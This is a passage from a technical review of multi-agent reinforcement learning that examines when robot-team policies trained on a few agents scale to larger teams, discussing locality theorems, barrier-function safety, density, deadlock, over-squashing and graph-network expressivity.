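HetNet shares weights within each class, so it can transfer as long as the classes stay the same. Earlier versions could not transfer between grid sizes because they encoded a robot's position as a list with one entry per cell. A network for a 5 × 5 grid took 25 entries and could not accept the 100 of a 10 × 10 grid. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* replaces the list with a small map of the grid. Convolution layers scan the map, and a pooling layer averages the result into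 a vector that has the same length for any grid size.

The experiments use three sizes of Predator-Capture-Prey:

| Setting | Sensing robots | Acting robots | Grid | Robots per 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 5 × 5 | 12 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 10 × 10 | 5 |
| Large | 6 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 2.5 |

HetNet's larger teams are more spread out than its smaller ones, unlike the teams in InforMARL and in GCBF+'s crowded tests, so collisions are a minor issue and searching is much harder. Two sensing robots that each see a 3 × 3 block can together see at most 17 of the small grid's 25 cells, or 68%, because their views always overlap by at least one cell. Six of them can see at most 54 of the large grid's 400 cells, or 13.5%.

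The HetNet researchers first trained three robots on the small grid until performance stopped improving. For this stage they widened the sensing robots' view from a single cell to a 3 × 3 block, to match the medium setting. They then moved the weights to the team of five and continued training. The transferred team needed about 3 million samples to get below 20 steps per episode, compared with about 15 million for a team trained from scratch.

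The paper reports this saving as a 389.51% improvement in sample efficiency, meaning that training from scratch took nearly five times as many samples. The figure of 3 million appears to cover only training on the medium grid. Adding the samples from the small grid makes the full saving smaller, although simulating three robots on 25 cells takes little compute.

The move to ten robots is harder to classify, but the robots probably kept learning after the transfer. The paper says the researchers deployed a policy trained on the medium grid to the large one, which sounds like zero-shot transfer, but the results are learning curves, and their caption describes the policy as trained via transfer. The transferred policy did better than the other methods did when trained from scratch, but the paper gives no sample count for this step to compare with HetNet's own training from scratch.

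In FireCommander, a policy transferred from three robots to five also beat other methods trained from scratch. These results are good evidence that HetNet weights trained on a small team give a larger team a head start, but there are no measured results for using those weights without further training.

Policies that take each robot's capabilities as input have scaled further without retraining. Howell and colleagues trained transport robots by policy gradient in teams of four, then used the same policy in teams of 15. Kim and colleagues scaled a mixed team from 8 robots to 128, but they trained it by imitation, and the larger team contained only kinds of robot from the training team.

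## Why should a policy trained on a few agents work for many, and when does it fail?

A robot in a team of three and a robot in a team of a thousand can be in the same situation. If each has two teammates in range, one to the left and one behind, the policy receives the same input in both teams. A policy that works in the small team should then work in the large one. This locality argument holds only if distant agents have little effect on what an agent should do now, and if the large team puts its members in situations that came up in the small team's training.

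### How fast influence fades with distance

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies agents on a fixed graph. An agent's next state depends on its own action and current state, and on its neighbours' current states. Its reward depends only on its own state and action, and the team maximises the average of all the agents' discounted rewards. In one of the paper's examples, each agent is a stretch of road, its state is the length of its queues, and cars move only between roads that meet.

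Let Qᵢ(s, a) be agent i's expected discounted reward if the network starts in states s with actions a. Compare two starting points, (s, a) and (s′, a′), that are identical for every agent within κ edges of agent i and may differ in any way further out. The network has the exponential decay property if, for all such pairs,

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c · ρ^(κ+1)

where c is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. Qu and colleagues prove that the property always holds in their model, with ρ equal to the discount factor γ and c = r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. The reason is that influence moves one edge per time step. A queue four roads away cannot affect this road's queue for the next three steps, so only rewards from step four onwards can differ, and discounting has already shrunk those.

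This guarantee is general but weak. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 10. For κ = 3, the bound allows a difference of 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. The bound falls below 1% of the maximum only when κ reaches 43, which is more than the width of most robot teams.

The bound tightens if each agent's behaviour quickly approaches its long-run average. If, under any policy, the gap between the two shrinks by a factor μ at each step, ρ becomes γμ. With μ = 0.5, ρ is 0.45, and ρ^(κ+1) falls below 1% at κ = 5. Without discounting, decay is not guaranteed. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves it only when agents affect one another weakly enough, though decay also appeared in many randomly generated problems.

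Influence still decays with distance when agents communicate. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives the same decay rate, γ, for policies that use the neighbours' states as well as the agent's own. But if an action draws on several rounds of messages, influence can cross several edges per time step. With three rounds, the neighbourhood needed for the same guarantee is about three times as wide.

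The theorem supports the idea that distant agents matter little, but it does not cover moving a policy to another team. Qu and colleagues' algorithm trains a separate policy for each agent on the network where the agents will run, whereas transfer requires the agents to share weights and follow the same rules of motion. The theorem also assumes a fixed graph, but robots gain and lose neighbours as they move. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that training keeps visiting every combination of states and actions within κ edges of each agent, which a small team in a large space may never do.

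### One safety function for any team size

The theorem behind GCBF+ does allow agents to move. Zhang and colleagues prove that one barrier function h can keep a team of any size free of collisions, under these conditions:

- The value of h for a robot depends only on what lies within its sensing radius R, and an object's effect on h fades smoothly to zero as its distance approaches R.
- For every possible arrangement of the team, the robots have actions that satisfy dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 for every robot at once.
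- Whenever h is at least zero for every robot, nobody is in a collision.
- The team starts with h at least zero for every robot, and the robots' actions vary smoothly with the state and always satisfy the inequality.

The fading matters because an agent's neighbours change. If a new neighbour affected h at full strength as soon as it came into range, h could jump from positive to negative, and no action could prevent it. With fading, h changes continuously and the inequality keeps it from crossing zero. Zhang and colleagues did not force their network to fade out distant neighbours, but its attention weights approached zero near the sensing radius.

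Because robots take up space, each can have only a limited number of neighbours, however large the team is. On the plane, the robots have a radius of 0.05 and sense others up to 0.5 away. Every robot within range therefore lies inside a circle of radius 0.55, which can hold at most 0.55² / 0.05² = 121 non-overlapping robots, including the one at the centre. Any neighbourhood that occurs in a team of 10,000 could also occur in a team of 121.

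Training used eight robots, so no robot had more than seven others in range. The theorem requires the inequality to hold in every arrangement, including the crowded ones that eight robots cannot form. The theorem therefore explains why transfer is possible, but it does not guarantee that the trained network is safe in a crowd.

### Very large teams with few links each

Schmidt and Cui (2026), in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, analyse teams that grow without limit while each agent keeps only a few links. They describe a team by the share of agents with each kind of neighbourhood, meaning the pattern of links around an agent and the states of the agents in it. If these shares converge as the team grows, so does the best achievable average reward. A policy that is optimal in the limit is then nearly optimal for any large enough team.

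This supports transfer from one large team to a larger one, but gives less support for starting with a handful of agents. In a 3 × 3 square grid, 8 of the 9 robots are on the border and have fewer than four neighbours, so a policy trained on that team mostly learns how to behave at the edge. In a 32 × 32 grid, only 124 of the 1,024 robots, or 12%, are on the border.

Schmidt and Cui also prove that with T steps left, an agent's best action depends only on agents within T edges. A graph network with fewer than T rounds of message passing can still come close to optimal. If the policy uses only information from within k edges, the loss shrinks as k grows, at least as fast as a constant times λᵏ, where λ = βΔ. Here Δ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and β is the most that a change in one neighbour's state can shift the probabilities of an agent's next state.

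The proof assumes that βΔ² is below 1, where Δ is the number of neighbours and β is the most that each one can shift those probabilities. With four neighbours, β must be below 1/16, or about 6%. With twelve, it must be below 1/144, or about 0.7%. A robot about to hit its neighbour is affected far more than that. The guarantee therefore suits systems with many weak influences, and it fails first where agents are crowded together.

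The experiments are small epidemic-control problems on fixed graphs. In one, 60 people form 20 separate triangles, and five start out infected, either concentrated in a few triangles or spread over many. The best response differs between the two cases, which a method that receives only overall statistics cannot tell apart. The graph network learned to respond correctly to each. The experiments do not test transfer to larger teams. The graph-network method also averages vectors over the whole graph at every step to choose the policy that all agents follow, so agents with short-range radios could not run it as it stands.

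### Density matters more than the number of agents

If the agents' inputs come from their neighbourhoods, the number of neighbours is a better measure of how far a test departs from training than the number of agents. For N robots placed at random in an area A, the expected number within distance R of any point is about

N · πR² / A

GCBF+ was trained with 8 robots in a 4 × 4 square with R = 0.5, which gives an average of 8 × 0.785 / 16, or about 0.4, robots per neighbourhood (0.34 without the robot itself). The most crowded test had 12.6 per neighbourhood, about 32 times as many, with a team 128 times as large.

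Training rarely produces a group, which the averages don't show. Ignoring the edges of the square, a training robot starts with nobody in range 70% of the time, one other robot 25% of the time, and three or more about 0.3% of the time. In the crowded test, nearly every robot starts with three or more. Training robots meet more often once they cross paths on the way to their goals, and GCBF+ learns from whole runs, but the network still learns mostly from open space.

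Going by the formula, shrinking the training area should also help prepare a policy for crowds without adding robots, but a robot in a team of eight can have at most seven neighbours. If each robot is expected to work with twelve neighbours, some of the training needs at least thirteen robots.

### When everyone is safe and nobody arrives

Crowding also causes deadlock, which a safety guarantee does not prevent. If robots block one another and all stop, h stays constant, so dh/dt = 0 and the inequality continues to hold. The robots are safe but never reach their goals. Deadlock is probably why fewer of GCBF+'s robots arrived as density rose, and Zhang and colleagues are looking at adding a higher-level planner to resolve it.

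Traffic jams also weaken the locality argument. If a doorway lets one robot through per second, eight robots clear it in eight seconds, so waiting is a good rule for a small team. With 1,024 robots, the last one waits about 17 minutes, and those at the back would do better to use a second door across the building. To know this, they need the length of the queue and the state of the other door, both far outside their range. Training in a small team would not have taught them to ask for this information.

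### Squeezing distant information through a few edges

More rounds of message passing can bring in information from further away, but that information weakens with distance. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026) measures the weakening by how much agent i's vector after several rounds changes when agent j's starting vector changes. In the earlier example, where each robot adds half the sum of its neighbours' numbers to its own, a robot two edges away had a weight of one quarter. In a line of robots using the same rule, a robot ten edges away has a weight of 1/1,024 after ten rounds.

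The same small factor multiplies the gradient during backpropagation, so a robot ten edges from the one that needs its report gets almost no signal about how to encode it.

This rapid loss is called over-squashing, and it arises when information from many agents has to fit into vectors of fixed length. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) separates two causes that other work tends to merge. The first is a topological bottleneck, which is a shortage of paths. For example, if 50 robots in one room are linked to 50 in the next through a single robot in the doorway, and vectors have 64 numbers, one such vector has to represent everything the robots in the first room report. The second is a computational bottleneck, which is too many messages for one vector. It can occur after a single round, as when a robot is surrounded by 40 others, even if that robot needs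 nothing from further away.

The usual account of over-squashing assumes that the number of agents within reach grows exponentially with each round. Growth is slower for robots on a floor with short-range radios, because only so many fit within range. In a square grid where each robot has four neighbours, 13 robots lie within two edges of any robot, counting itself, and 221 lie within ten. In a branching network with the same number of neighbours per agent but no branches that meet, about 118,000 lie within ten. Long-range links such as ExpoComm's, which let information reach twice as many agents at each step, bring back the exponential growth.

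Adding links gives information more ways around a doorway. It also gives each agent more neighbours, which worsens the second kind of bottleneck and makes the assumption that βΔ² is below 1 less likely to hold. Cutting links, however, can disconnect distant agents.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers worry too much about over-squashing, and reports no consistent gain in accuracy from reducing it. Its evidence comes from general graph learning, where many tasks may need little distant information. Collision avoidance probably needs little too, but over-squashing is more likely to hurt a team that has to divide up a whole building.

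### Neighbourhoods that a graph network cannot tell apart

Even nearby information can be ambiguous. Suppose six robots with identical observations form either one ring of six or two separate triangles. In both cases, every robot has two neighbours, and the neighbours send identical messages. After any number of rounds, all six robots hold the same vector in both arrangements, so the network cannot respond differently to the two.

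Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace this limit to the Weisfeiler–Leman test, an older procedure for comparing graphs. The test gives each node a colour based on its data, then repeatedly recolours it according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Message passing cannot distinguish anything that the test cannot. They also prove that two agents with the same observation get the same output if swapping them, with a suitable relabelling of the others, leaves the graph unchanged. Such agents cannot take on different roles unless they pick their actions at random.

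A policy can give identical agents different actions if each agent's observation includes either a unique index or random numbers drawn afresh at every step. With either addition, a large enough network can also approximate any function that treats agents alike.

Box Pushing was built to test this. In it, ten robots must work out whether they are attached to one large box or two small ones, and the two cases produce communication graphs that ordinary message passing cannot tell apart. The experiments add the remedies to six existing methods and also include Predator-Prey, which does not need the extra expressive power. In the "random" columns, random numbers made up a quarter of each observation. T-IC3Net is IC3Net with TarMAC's attention.

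| Method | Box Pushing: unchanged | Box Pushing: index | Box Pushing: random | Predator-Prey: unchanged | Predator-Prey: index | Predator-Prey: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 78.6% | 82.9% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 47.6% |
| DGN | 60.3% | 75.6% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| IC3Net | 49.0% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 95.2% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| MAGIC | 95.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 45.1% |
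| TarMAC | 62.9% | 57.8% | 67.9% | 16.9% | 24.0% | 8.6% |
| T-IC3Net | 55.8% | 59.6% | 64.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.3% |

Adding random numbers raised the average for every method in Box Pushing, though CommNet's gain was well within the margin of error. In Predator-Prey, it roughly halved the success of CommNet and MAGIC. Morris and colleagues found that random numbers slow learning, especially when rewards are rare. The unchanged methods did better in Box Pushing than the theory might suggest. A robot with memory can alternate between the moves for small and large boxes, so it can shift either kind, only more slowly.

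The index did best in another task, in which four drones with identical observations had to spread out to find a target. When each agent always took its most probable action, IC3Net needed 13.3 steps with neither random numbers nor the index, 11.4 when random numbers made up three quarters of the observation, and 10.1 with the index.

The random numbers work for any team size, whereas an index for ten robots has no entry for an eleventh. This advantage matters for a policy meant for larger teams, but these experiments did not test it.

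Relative positions remove much of the problem for physical robots. A robot's neighbours stand at different angles in a triangle than in a ring of six, so a network with relative positions on its edges can tell the two arrangements apart. Near-ties remain a problem, as with the two robots in the corridor, where a small measurement error decides which one gives way.

### A reward that gets noisier as the team grows

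Large teams are also harder to train, because an agent's own contribution is hard to distinguish from the other variation in a shared reward. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), citing Kuba and colleagues, reports that the variance of an agent's gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of agents. A team of 1,000 then needs about 100 times as many samples as a team of ten to estimate a gradient of the same size with the same accuracy.

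Its remedy is to mix in a second gradient from a guidance signal whose variance does not depend on N. Let J be the variance of the ordinary gradient, G that of the guidance gradient, and q the correlation between them, which the proof takes to be negative. With the best mixture, the variance is

J · G · (1 − q²) / ( J + G + 2q√(JG) )

If G = 1 and q = −0.5, this is 0.96 when J = 10 and 0.77 when J = 1,000. The noise stays bounded for any team size, provided the task has such a guidance signal.

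An agent can also reduce the variance of its gradient by leaving out the rewards of agents it hardly affects. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves bounds on this reduction, which grows with the number of unrelated agents. Qu and colleagues' algorithm counts only the value of agents within κ edges. In a square grid of 1,024 agents with κ = 2, an interior agent learns from 13 agents' rewards instead of all 1,024. If each agent's reward has independent, equally strong noise, the variance falls by a factor of nearly 80. Leaving out the other agents adds a small systematic error to the gradient, and the bound on that error shrinks as ρ^(κ+1).

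Rashwan and colleagues' diffusion critic makes a similar trade-off. Reward noise does not affect a finished policy that runs unchanged on a larger team, but it becomes a problem again if the larger team has to keep learning, for example to adjust to a denser space.

### Weights for a robot that was not there

Differences between agents do not undermine locality, since Qu and colleagues' theorem holds when every agent has its own policy. But extending a trained team to more agents also requires a policy that the added agents can use, and a team with separate networks, such as HetGPPO's, has none. Duan and colleagues' BayesG gives each junction its own policy and critic, so it had to train all 167 junctions directly.

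Copying an existing robot's weights to a new robot can fail even when their hardware is identical. Suppose that when two robots meet in a corridor, robot 1 has learned to pull into a recess and robot 2 to drive through. A second pair with copied weights will work on its own, but if robot 2 meets its copy, both will drive through and collide, because robot 2 never met a robot with its own policy during training.

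If robots of the same class share weights, those weights supply the missing rule for any new robot of a known class. Training also covers meetings between robots of the same class, if the class has at least two members. The density formula then applies to each class separately. If a truck had one drone in range at a time during training but has five in the larger team, its weights for drone messages are applied to an unfamiliar input, even if its total number of neighbours is the same.

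A shared network with a class label generalizes equally far. Morris and colleagues point out that their theory covers mixed teams if the observation includes each agent's type. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same extension for GCBF+, whose theorem assumes that all robots have the same dynamics.

Giving a policy the robots' capabilities as input also lets it work for new kinds of robot, as long as the capabilities of the new robot and its neighbours are close to those in training. A policy trained with robots that sense up to 0.6 metres may position a robot badly beside one that senses 2 metres, even if the first robot's own capabilities match those in training.
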